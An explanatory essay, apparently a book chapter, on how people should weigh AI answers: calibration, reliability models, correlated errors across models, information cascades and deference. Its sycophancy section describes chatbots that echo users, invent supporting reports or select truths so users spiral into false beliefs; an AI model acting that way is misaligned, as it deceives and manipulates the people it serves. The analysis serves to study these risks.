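
Even a well-calibrated model can mislead people if its confidence doesn't show in its answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with a model's answers and explanations, but not its token probabilities, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They used the AUROC to compare how well the token probabilities and the participants' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones.

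| Model | Token probabilities | People reading its usual explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The participants did little better than chance, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at spotting errors. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at it either.

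Participants responded to phrases such as "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the token probabilities, participants' judgements were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, though, their own final answers were no more accurate. They could tell that the model was probably wrong but didn't know enough to correct it.

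These models are old, and newer ones may express doubt more often, but their wording can still mislead. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested 19 models on 11 expressions of probability and found that most ranked the expressions much as people do. A few, however, were no better than chance at translating their own numbers into words and back.

### Can one number express ignorance?

A stated probability alone doesn't distinguish balanced evidence from ignorance. One chatbot might give a probability of 0.5 that a medicine interacts with grapefruit juice because good studies support both answers equally, and another might give the same number because it has no information about the medicine.

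Some philosophers and statisticians represent a state of belief with a set of probability distributions. A claim's lower and upper probabilities are the lowest and highest probabilities that distributions in the set assign to it. Balanced evidence might give 0.5 for both, while near-total ignorance might give a lower probability of 0.05 and an upper probability of 0.95.

In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) build such sets by fine-tuning several versions of one model on the same data with different settings. The system commits to an answer only if its lower probability is above the upper probability of every alternative. Suppose three versions give "yes" probabilities of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65. The lower probability of "yes" is 0.55 and the upper probability of "no" is 0.45, so the system answers "yes". If the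 versions give 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90, the average is still 0.60, but the lower probability of "yes" is 0.30 and the upper probability of "no" is 0.70, so the system presents both answers as possible.

On multiple-choice questions, systems built from three small open models committed to an answer 73% to 91% of the time and were right in 89% to 98% of those cases. When the researchers corrupted the passages the questions were based on, the systems committed 65% to 71% of the time instead of 87% to 92%. In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) take a simpler approach and ask a model to state the lower and upper probabilities itself.

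An interval measured by disagreement between versions can be too narrow, because all the versions share one underlying network. If that network has learned a common myth, the versions may all agree on it. Intervals are also harder to grade than single probabilities. An interval from 0 to 1 is never wrong, but it is even less informative than always stating the base rate.

Defenders of precise credences reply that a whole probability distribution, rather than one number, describes a state of belief. The distribution also covers what the chatbot would think after reading a new study, and the two chatbots that now say 0.5 would differ about that. They also object that a set of credences can widen, or fail to narrow, when new evidence arrives. Suppose the patient's credences in an interaction range from 0.02 to 0.5. After a "yes" with a likelihood ratio of 9, they range from about 0.16 to 0.9,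 a wider interval even though she has learned something. If she had started with the full range from 0 to 1, no answer with a finite likelihood ratio could have narrowed it.

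## How should a person update on an AI's word when its reliability is uncertain?

The patient's likelihood ratio of 9 depends on her knowing how accurate the chatbot is. If she doesn't, a surprising "yes" may mean that the medicine interacts with grapefruit juice, or that the chatbot is unreliable.

### Reliable or random

The simplest model of this problem comes from the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, who had scientific instruments in mind. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, suppose that an instrument is either fully reliable, and always right, or a randomizer, whose reports have nothing to do with the truth. Applied to a chatbot, the model needs three numbers:

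- h, the user's credence in the claim before she asks
- r, her credence that the chatbot is reliable, which I​n this model is all that "trust" means
- a, the probability that a randomizer answers "yes".

Before she asks, the truth of the claim and the chatbot's reliability are independent. Suppose the patient asks about a second medicine, with h = 0.3, r = 0.6 and a = 0.5. Her credence then divides as follows.

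| | Chatbot answers "yes" | Chatbot answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable, claim true | 0.18 | 0 |
| Reliable, claim false | 0 | 0.42 |
| Random, claim true | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Random, claim false | 0.14 | 0.14 |

A "yes" can come from a reliable chatbot only if the claim is true, which has probability hr. It can come from a randomizer either way, with probability (1 − r)a. So

P(yes) = hr + (1 − r)a.

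The claim is true in all of the first part and in a share h of the second, while the chatbot is reliable only in the first part. Conditionalizing on "yes" therefore gives

P(claim given yes) = h[r + (1 − r)a] / [hr + (1 − r)a]

P(reliable given yes) = hr / [hr + (1 − r)a].

With the patient's numbers, a "yes" from the chatbot raises her credence in the interaction from 0.3 to 0.24 / 0.38, or 0.63, and lowers her trust in the chatbot from 0.6 to 0.18 / 0.38, or 0.47. These changes are consistent. She thought an interaction unlikely, so she expected a reliable chatbot to answer "no" most of the time, and a "yes" makes it more likely that she is dealing with a randomizer. A "no" would have raised her trust to 0.68 and lowered her credence in the interaction to 0.10.

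A "yes" raises trust exactly when h > a, that is, when a reliable source was more likely than an unreliable one to give that answer. The new trust, hr / [hr + (1 − r)a], exceeds r when h > hr + (1 − r)a, which simplifies to h > a. If unreliable chatbots answer "yes" 90% of the time, even a "yes" to something the patient thinks 80% likely should lower her trust.

After a single answer, a person who doesn't know whether the chatbot is reliable updates her belief by the same amount as if she knew it was right 80% of the time, because the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4, in both cases. Her updates in the two cases start to differ when she asks again.

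### Asking again

Two independent "yes" answers from a source known to be right 80% of the time have a combined likelihood ratio of 16, which raises a credence of 0.3 to 0.87. When the chatbot's reliability is unknown, the patient has to consider both answers together. A reliable chatbot gives two correct answers, while a randomizer answers "yes" twice with probability a², or 0.25. Her credence in the interaction rises only to 0.75, because if the first answer was random, the second was too. Her trust in the chatbot recovers to 0.64, since a randomizer would often have given conflicting answers.

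Even this improvement depends on unreliable chatbots changing their answers, which GPT-OSS-120B rarely did in Andrews and Sarkar's tests. If an unreliable chatbot would always repeat its first answer, a second "yes" is certain after the first, and the patient's credence should stay at 0.63.

Bovens and Hartmann show that when one instrument confirms two different consequences of a hypothesis, the second confirmation sometimes lowers the probability of the hypothesis. Suppose the patient has a credence of 0.5 that her medicine harms the liver. Two rare side effects each occur with 30% of medicines that harm the liver and 10% of those that don't, independently of each other. Her credence that the chatbot is reliable is only 0.3, and she thinks an unreliable one would answer "yes" 90% of the time, whatever the truth. When the chatbot confirms the first side effect, her credence that the medicine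 harms the liver rises to 0.522. When it confirms the second, that credence falls to 0.510. Because both side effects are rare, two confirmations in a row suggest that the chatbot answers "yes" to everything, and her credence that it is reliable drops from 0.3 to 0.09 after the first answer and to 0.03 after the second.

### A source that may be systematically wrong

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, the worst possible source provides no information. But a source can also be wrong more often than chance, and then its "yes" is evidence for "no". Erik Olsson's Laputa model, described in *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization* (2013), allows for this. It replaces the single number r with a probability distribution τ(x), where x is the source's chance of giving the right answer. A source with x = 1 is always right, one with x = 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and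 one with x = 0 is always wrong.

Let M be the mean of this distribution. After a "yes", the new credence in the claim is

Mh / [Mh + (1 − M)(1 − h)],

and the new distribution is

τ(x) × [xh + (1 − x)(1 − h)] / [Mh + (1 − M)(1 − h)].

The second formula gives more weight to values of x that made the answer probable. It follows that the mean changes by

(2h − 1) × (variance of τ) / P(yes),

so trust rises when h is above 0.5 and falls when h is below it. It also moves further when the user is less sure how reliable the source is. With h = 0.3 and τ(x) = 2x, a mildly trusting distribution with a mean of 0.67, a "yes" raises belief to 0.46 and lowers trust to 0.62.

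A person who can represent a systematic error won't necessarily recognise it. For example, a chatbot might repeatedly answer "yes" about a false claim to a user who starts with h = 0.5 and τ(x) = 2x. The first answer raises her credence to 0.67 without changing her trust. She now expects a "yes", so the second answer raises her credence to 0.80 and her trust to 0.70. After the third, she is 90% sure of the false claim and her trust is 0.75. If she had started with M = 0.5 instead, she would have avoided the error, but she could not have learned anything about the claim from that chatbot's answers.

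### The bootstrapping problem

Merdes and colleagues tested both models in simulations. Each simulated person received ten reports from one source and revised belief and trust after every report. The source's true accuracy ranged from 0 to 100%, and the people began with trust of about two-thirds. For comparison, another simulated person kept trust fixed at that level. When everyone began with a credence of 0.5 in the claim, revising trust made almost no difference to the average Brier score, and everyone did poorly with sources that were usually wrong.

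The researchers then gave the simulated people the correct base rate of true claims as their starting credence. This helped those using Olsson's model identify bad sources, but many of their final beliefs were still inaccurate. When the base rate was close to 0 or 1, people in both models practically ignored the reports.

These people got poor results partly because they did not remember enough. After the first "yes", the patient's credences are 0.63 in the interaction and 0.47 in the chatbot's reliability. If she puts those two numbers back into Bovens and Hartmann's formulas after a second "yes", she gets 0.83 and 0.53 instead of the correct 0.75 and 0.64. The formulas assume that the interaction and the chatbot's reliability are independent, but after the first "yes" they no longer are, because if the chatbot is reliable, the medicine certainly interacts. To avoid the mistake, she would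 have to remember every report and recalculate from the beginning.

Recalculating avoids these errors, but Merdes and colleagues think it makes revising trust pointless, because the final belief then follows from the original priors and the full list of reports. This seems too strong, since what the patient learns about the chatbot from one question can still properly affect how she treats its answer to another. However, they are right that the calculation can't supply a good starting estimate of reliability. They conclude that neither model solves the bootstrapping problem, in which a source gains trust by agreeing with what one already believes, and its reports then lend more support to those same beliefs.

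The problem can get worse when people learn from one another. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) simulated networks of 50 people who received evidence about a true claim and sometimes told their neighbours what they thought. People who revised their trust did better at first than those who kept it fixed, but when the evidence was 66% reliable, the fixed-trust group eventually overtook them. Some of the trust-revising networks split into opposed camps, in which people could come to treat the other side's reports as evidence for their own view.

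Many people test a chatbot by asking it about subjects they already know. Suppose a user is right about 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions and the chatbot is right about a share c, with independent errors. They will agree on a share

0.9c + 0.1(1 − c) = 0.1 + 0.8c

of the questions. A perfect chatbot will agree with her 90% of the time, so if she treats her own answers as the truth, she will think it makes mistakes on one question in ten. If she allows for her own errors, she can work backwards from the agreement rate to c. But if she is right only half the time, they will agree on half the questions however good the chatbot is, and the test is worthless.

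The calculation also fails if the user and the chatbot make the same mistakes. A chatbot that is only 90% accurate will look perfect to her if it has learned every popular myth she believes, because it will agree with her on all the questions. A chatbot that corrects one of her myths may lose her trust. If she is 90% sure of a false claim, and r = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the chatbot's correct "no" lowers her credence in the claim only to 0.69 but lowers her trust in the chatbot from 0.6 to 0.23.

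It is safer for a user to test the chatbot on questions whose answers she can check independently. Von Sydow and colleagues call this outcome-based updating and give the example of a pregnancy test, whose accuracy one can measure by waiting to see who is pregnant. The later observation could also be wrong, which in principle starts a regress, but a birth is far better evidence than a prior opinion. The test questions also need to resemble the ones she will rely on the chatbot to answer. Facts that an ordinary user already knows tend to be common in training text, and Kalai and colleagues' analysis suggests that models make more errors about facts that are rare in that text.

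### Do people revise belief and trust together?

Experiments with human sources suggest that people revise both their belief in a claim and their trust in its source, at least in the direction a Bayesian model predicts. In Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, 100 people gave an average probability of 0.32 that the UK stock market would crash within six months, and rated the reliability of economists at 0.60. They then read that an economist was completely certain of a crash. On average, they came to think a crash more likely and the economist less reliable, as Bovens and Hartmann's model predicts for an unlikely claim. When two more economists made the same prediction, trust in the first recovered, although the first had said nothing more. A second experiment with another 100 people showed the same pattern. Trust fell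 again when participants learned that the economists had all studied at one school, and so might share the same errors.

Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested separately how a source affects people's judgment of a claim and how a claim affects their judgment of its source. Participants rated how convincing a claim was from 0 to 10, then rated it again after learning who had made it. One claim, that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough, was attributed to either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Across six topics, reliable sources raised the ratings by about 1.8 points and unreliable ones lowered them by 0.7. Other participants rated the source before and after reading the claim. Expected claims raised the source's rating by about half a point, and unexpected ones lowered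 it by 1.1.

When Collins and colleagues repeated the experiments with participants from an online labour market, they replicated every effect except the last, for which the results were inconclusive. In a final experiment, 416 people read a claim about an unfamiliar subject. Those who had just seen its speaker say something expected rated the claim 0.6 points more convincing than those who had seen the speaker say something unexpected. Nobody had mentioned reliability, so people apparently track a speaker's reliability without prompting.

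The fall in belief after hearing from an unreliable source fits Olsson's model better than Bovens and Hartmann's, in which a useless source leaves belief unchanged. Guo and colleagues' small language models, by contrast, moved slightly towards a malicious actor's suggestions. But the participants rated how convincing a claim was, not how probable. Some may have given a lower score because a drug addict makes a poor advocate, without thinking the claim less likely to be true.

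### What is a flatterer's agreement worth?

Agreement usually raises trust in a source, but sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with the user whatever the truth, reverses this effect. Suppose a user is 70% confident in each of ten unrelated opinions, and 70% of such opinions are true. A chatbot agrees with all ten. If she initially thought it equally likely to be perfectly reliable or to answer by coin toss, she should now be 97% sure that it is reliable, because a reliable source agrees with her more often than a coin does. But a sycophantic chatbot agrees with her even more often. In Bovens and Hartmann's terms, a is the probability that an unreliable source endorses a claim, and for this chatbot a = 1 for whatever answer she favours. Her credence h can't be greater than 1, so agreement can never raise her trust.

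Most chatbots are presumably neither perfect nor pure flatterers. Suppose that a chatbot echoes the user's leaning with probability s, and otherwise gives an honest answer that is right 90% of the time. If she leans towards "yes", the chatbot agrees with probability s + 0.9(1 − s) when she is right and s + 0.1(1 − s) when she is wrong. The likelihood ratio of its agreement is therefore

(0.9 + 0.1s) / (0.1 + 0.9s).

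The AI disagrees only when it isn't echoing her, with probability 0.1(1 − s) if she is right and 0.9(1 − s) if she is wrong. The factor (1 − s) cancels, so the likelihood ratio for disagreement is 1/9 for any s below 1. The table shows the effect on someone who starts with a credence of 0.7.

| Probability of echoing, s | Likelihood ratio of agreement | Credence after agreement | Credence after disagreement | How often it disagrees |
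|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 34% |
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 3% |

If an AI echoes the user one time in ten, the likelihood ratio of its agreement falls by nearly half, because most of its false agreement now comes from flattery rather than honest error. Its disagreement is rarer but remains equally strong evidence. A user who doesn't know about the flattery will treat every agreement as having a ratio of 9. If the AI echoes her half the time (s = 0.5), her credence will be 0.95 when it should be 0.80.

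She can avoid the problem by not revealing which answer she favours, although the chatbot may infer it from her wording or from earlier in the conversation. The result for disagreement also depends on the assumption that the chatbot contradicts her only when it is being honest. If developers tried to correct sycophancy by training a chatbot to object more often, some of its objections would be as uninformative as sycophantic agreement.

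*BASIL* (2025) points out that a user's opinion is evidence, so a rational chatbot should respond to it. The framework therefore counts as sycophantic only the part of a chatbot's shift towards that opinion that its own prior probabilities and likelihoods can't explain. But even a rational shift makes the chatbot's agreement weaker evidence for the user. Its answer already takes her opinion into account, so she counts that opinion twice if she treats the answer as independent of her own.

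### Ideal reasoners and sycophantic chatbots

Over a long conversation, small errors of this kind can build up. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models a user who proposes a hypothesis to a chatbot, which supplies examples generated as if that hypothesis were true. The user treats them as a fair sample from the world. Suppose she has a credence of 0.7 in one hypothesis and 0.3 in its rival, and proposes one of them at random with those probabilities. With enough examples, she will become almost certain of whichever she proposed, even though she is no more likely to favour the right hypothesis than before.

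In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated back-and-forth conversations to explain reports of people who became convinced of outlandish ideas after talking with chatbots at length. A user starts with a credence of 0.5 in a true claim, such as that vaccines are safe, and talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds. In each round she states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her credences. The chatbot looks at two facts, each with a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood, and reports one.

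In each round, the chatbot is sycophantic with probability π. When it is, it gives whichever report will most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, even if it has to invent one. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random. The user assumes that it always picks at random, so she multiplies her odds by 1.5 in favour of whichever side the report supports. Once reports for the falsehood outnumber reports against it by 12, she is at least 99% sure of it. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral.

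They ran 10,000 conversations at each level of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot but significantly more common even at π = 0.1. At π = 1, half the users spiralled, because nothing they read depended on the truth and their first stated opinion tended to decide the outcome. A chatbot that invented reports at random, without regard to the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals at every level above 0, so the flattery did harm beyond that of the false reports alone.

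The first remedy tested was to stop the chatbot from inventing anything. This reduced spirals, but they still became more common as π rose, because the chatbot could choose which truths to report. If the user states the false opinion, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the two facts supports it, compared with 40% for a fact picked at random. For someone already convinced of the falsehood, the share of reports in its favour is 0.4 + 0.24π. This exceeds one half when π is above about 0.42, so true reports alone will then tend to entrench the false belief.

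The second remedy was to warn the user. An informed user knows how the sycophantic strategy works but not how often the chatbot follows it (π), so she starts by treating all values of π as equally likely and revises their probabilities along with her belief about vaccines. She spiralled much less often than the uninformed user. Her risk was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot for π between 0.1 and 0.5, but it declined from 0.6 upwards, where the flattery became obvious. With both remedies, spirals were still rarer than for uninformed users, but significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot from π = 0.2 upwards. The sycophantic chatbot that told only truths misled informed users more often than the one that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

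The "ideal Bayesians" of the title are therefore of two kinds. The uninformed user applies Bayes' theorem correctly to a false assumption about where her evidence comes from, and the theorem does not protect her from the resulting errors. The informed user's risk of being misled is bounded. When a claim is true, the likelihood ratio in favour of its denial has an expected value of 1 however much evidence arrives, so the probability that the ratio ever reaches 99 is at most 1/99. If she starts at 0.5, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood is therefore at most about 1%, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible, though it can be higher at a particular level.

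Chandra and colleagues stress that a risk of that size would still affect many people if hundreds of millions use chatbots. Real users may do worse than the informed simulated user, since few know exactly how a chatbot selects what it tells them. But they may also do better, because they can look up the vaccine study, while the simulated user hears only from the chatbot.

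## How much does agreement between AI systems, or between an AI and a person, add?

A user who doubts a chatbot can ask a second one. Suppose the patient has a credence of 0.5 that her medicine interacts with grapefruit juice. She asks two chatbots that are each right 80% of the time, and both answer "yes". The first answer has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises her credence to 0.80. How much the second adds depends on how the two chatbots are connected.

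- If they err independently, the combined ratio is 16, and her credence should be 16/17, or 0.94.
- If the second always copies the first, it adds nothing and her credence should stay at 0.80.
- If the second copies half the time, both answer "yes" with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.72 when the medicine interacts, and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.12 when it doesn't. The combined ratio is 6, and her credence should be 6/7, or 0.86.

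If both chatbots learned the same myth from the same websites, the effect on her evidence is much the same as if one had copied the other.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual argument for asking several sources comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. If each voter is more likely than not to be right on a yes-or-no question, and the voters err independently, then a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict by majority vote, and its accuracy approaches certainty as it grows. If each voter is right 80% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 90% of the time, and among nine, 98%.

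Independence here means independence given the truth. Two good chatbots will agree on most questions because both are right. The theorem requires that when one is wrong, the other is no more likely to be wrong than usual. Hard questions are enough to break this condition, because they make everyone more likely to err.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested the theorem on nine language models from seven developers. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the right answer. A majority of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time, even allowing for differences in difficulty. The models' majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. When all nine models agreed, they were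 wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Kohli converts the average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, into an equivalent number of independent votes. For k judges it is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ).

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Asking the models to reason in writing made matters slightly worse.

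Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be worth four to six votes. This comparison probably overstates the humans' advantage, since the human majority also defined the right answers. But the models were worth only 2.7 votes even on questions where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, so ambiguous questions can't explain most of the models' shortfall.

### How often do models make the same mistakes?

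*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on two public sets of multiple-choice results. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one set (random choice would give 33%) and 42% on the other (random choice would give 13%). Random choice is a low baseline, though, because independent sources would also be drawn to a tempting wrong option.

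Errors in the answer key could also make models seem to share mistakes, since models that all gave the right answer would be marked wrong together. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this using questions that called for rough numerical estimates. The errors of 15 small models had a correlation of 0.59, which made 30 estimates from different models worth about 1.65 independent ones. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%.

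In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. If half the events occurred, the errors of two forecasters who picked numbers at random between 0.4 and 0.6 would have a correlation of about 0.99. So we can infer little from the 0.77 alone about how much the three models have in common.

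Even an accurate average correlation between models can understate how often they all fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems. Every model failed on the same 17 (5.2%), so no vote among them could have been right more than 94.8% of the time. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail on only about 2% of the problems.

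Spiro suggests, without testing this, that models share errors because developers train on much of the same web text, use similar feedback from human raters and build similar networks. Kim, Garg and their co-authors provide some evidence that shared methods matter. In the larger of their two sets, having the same developer was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement on wrong answers, and having the same basic architecture with about 8. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different developers. Perhaps the mistakes that better models still make are the ones that their common training text encourages.

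Developers also train models on one another's outputs. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave "teacher" models a deliberate flaw, ending lists one item early, and used them to grade the outputs of "student" models that almost never did this. One training method raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points. A second method raised it by less than 0.05 points at its standard setting, because it adjusts a student in proportion to the probability the student already gives an output. With longer training, some students trained with the second method also acquired the flaw.

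Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. For the patient's two chatbots, both error rates are 0.2, and copying half the time corresponds to a correlation of 0.5.

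| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Credence after both say "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0.94 |
| 0.26 | 8% | 0.89 |
| 0.36 | 10% | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 0.86 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.80 |

In one of Gorbett and colleagues' tests, which used probes to read 15 models' internal activations, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. The lower correlation would raise the patient's credence by only about one percentage point. She would gain more from better chatbots. If each were right 90% of the time, their agreement would raise her credence to 0.95 even with a correlation of 0.36. Using different families also made little difference to the pairs in the test. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another kind of probe, the cross-family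 pairs did slightly worse than the same-family pairs.

Users can catch some shared errors without knowing the right answer, by checking whether each model contradicts itself. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and also that 61 is larger than 72, both have made a mistake. But this check can't detect a falsehood that both models accept consistently.

Measuring the diversity of models directly may work better than inferring it from who developed them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared the structure of 38 models' answers to unrelated prompts. In majority votes, groups of five models chosen to differ on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups.

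### Combining a forecast with one's own evidence

The same problem arises when a person adds an AI's forecast to what she already knows. Suppose the patient reads an article that raises her credence from 0.5 to 0.7, and a chatbot that started from 0.5 reports 0.8. If their evidence is separate, she can multiply the odds (7/3 × 4) and reach a credence of 0.90. If the chatbot relied partly on the same article, multiplying the odds would count the article twice, a mistake economists call correlation neglect.

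Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, treat evidence as a collection of equally informative cues. Let λ be the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. If she and the AI have the same number of cues, the correct combination is

(her log-odds + the AI's log-odds) / (1 + λ).

With λ = 0.5, the patient's credence should be 0.82, not 0.90. Someone who ignores the overlap can be less accurate with an AI than without one. If she already has 90% of the AI's cues and gives its forecast full weight, the forecast will lower her accuracy unless the AI has at least 80% as many cues as she does. If she gives the forecast half weight, the threshold falls to 60%. Trusting the AI too little can therefore partly offset double counting.

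It seems natural to represent low trust as a belief that the AI has weak evidence. Kong and colleagues show that this doesn't work if the person still takes the forecast to be calibrated. In their model, the AI's log-odds x follow a normal distribution with variance 2τ, centred on τ if the claim is true and on −τ if it is false. A larger τ means better evidence. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio for a forecast x is then

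[(x + τ)² − (x − τ)²] / 4τ = x.

The τ cancels out, so how far the AI's forecast should move her doesn't depend on how precise she thinks the AI is. A calibrated AI with weak evidence will rarely report 90%, but when it does, she should give that report as much weight as a 90% from an AI with strong evidence. A bare "yes", however, should count for less when it comes from the AI with weaker evidence.

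Kong and colleagues therefore model trust separately, as a number β that multiplies the AI's log-odds. A person with β below 1 acts as if the AI's forecasts were too extreme. This can be rational, because language models are often overconfident. The cancellation also assumes that she treats the AI's evidence as independent of her own. When their evidence overlaps, the correct weights do depend on how informative the AI is.

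The researchers estimated β, the weight people gave the AI's log-odds, from an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with help from GPT-4o or the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Help raised accuracy from 61% to 82%, but β was only about 0.29, equivalent to treating a forecast of 90% as if it were 65%. GPT-4o alone was right 88% of the time and people using it 85%, so on average they would have done better to always adopt its answers. However, the researchers calculated the AI's log-odds from how often it answered each question correctly over repeated runs, and the participants never saw that figure. They may have given the AI little weight because they couldn't tell which of its answers were reliable.

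Radiologists who do see an AI's probabilities also tend to give them too little weight. In 2023 the economist Nikhil Agarwal and three co-authors had radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The radiologists reported probabilities, so the researchers could compare these with a Bayesian combination of the same evidence, using an expert panel's diagnoses as the truth. On average, the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes the radiologists' main departure from Bayes' theorem as "automation neglect", meaning that they underweighted the AI's information. They also failed to allow for the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own, which came largely from the same image.

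Such habits may change with experience. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but by the second year only 12%. We can't tell from agreement rates whether this was an improvement, because that depends on how many of the rejected findings were real.

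### When everyone sees the same AI

People often see what others have decided but not why. Suppose readers take turns judging whether a news story is real or fake, and each reader's private impression is right 70% of the time. The first two say "fake". The third has the impression that it is real, but the earlier verdicts probably reflect two impressions that outweigh hers, so she says "fake" too. She would have said "fake" whatever her impression, so her verdict gives the fourth reader no new information, and he is in the same position as she was. A thousand unanimous verdicts may therefore rest on two impressions. Economists call this an information cascade.

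*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models readers who judge in turn and all see the same AI label. If readers think the AI is at least as accurate as their own impressions, the first will follow the label whatever her own impression, and so will everyone after her. The crowd is then only as accurate as the AI. If the AI is right 85% of the time, ten readers who agree with it provide no more evidence than the label does, but an observer who took them for ten independent judges would be 99.98% confident that they were right.

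If readers think the AI is less accurate than they are, their impressions can still affect the outcome. A cascade in favour of the label starts once its supporters outnumber its opponents by one, and a cascade against it starts once the opponents lead by two. If readers' impressions are right 70% of the time, the crowd keeps 89% of the AI's correct labels and overturns 62% of its wrong ones.

Lu and colleagues conclude that over-trusting a weak AI does more harm than under-trusting a strong one. In their simulation, an AI that was right 55% of the time led to a correct consensus in about 77% of cases when readers recognised its weakness, but only 55% when they over-trusted it. By their formula, readers who treat a 90% accurate AI as weaker than themselves reach the right consensus 86% of the time, only four percentage points below the AI's own accuracy. Until the AI's accuracy passes about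 84.5%, the crowd does better not to follow it automatically, even if the AI is more accurate than any single reader.

This asymmetry depends on readers being fairly good judges. Lu and colleagues also analysed an experiment in which participants' own impressions of news stories were right only about 51.5% of the time, while the AI was right 75% of the time. With those figures, the same formula gives 75% accuracy for a crowd that follows the AI and 60% for one that under-trusts it. Over-trusting an AI that is right 55% of the time would not make such a crowd less accurate, because the crowd would do no better by itself.

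On average, participants gave an AI label about half the weight of their own impression, though about a fifth gave it at least equal weight. The label counted for as much as three or four earlier participants' verdicts when participants formed their impression before seeing it, and for about six when they saw it first.

One remedy is to show different readers different AI predictions. Lu and colleagues simulated a crowd in which 40% of readers gave the AI too much weight and the rest too little. The crowd's accuracy rose from 85% to 99% when each reader saw a separate prediction instead of one shared label, even though each prediction was still right only 85% of the time. But the simulated predictions had independent errors. The gain would presumably be much smaller if their errors were as correlated as those of the models in Kohli's panel.

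## When should a person let an AI's judgement replace their own?

So far the patient has treated the chatbot's answer as evidence to combine with what she already thinks. If the chatbot is far more reliable about medicines than she is, she might do better to set her own opinion aside and believe its answer. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether to treat human experts this way, and some now ask the same question about AI.

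### Adopting an expert's credence

The simplest rule is the deference principle:

P(H given that the expert's credence in H is x) = x.

If the chatbot's credence in an interaction is 0.8, the patient's should become 0.8 too, whatever it was before. Her earlier credence still limits what she can expect the chatbot's to be. If she plans to defer, the martingale property requires her present credence to equal the average of the credences the chatbot might have, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose hers is 0.2 and she knows that the chatbot's is either 0.1 or 0.9. She must then think there is a one-in-eight chance that it is 0.9, since 1/8 × 0.9 + 7/8 × 0.1 = 0.2.

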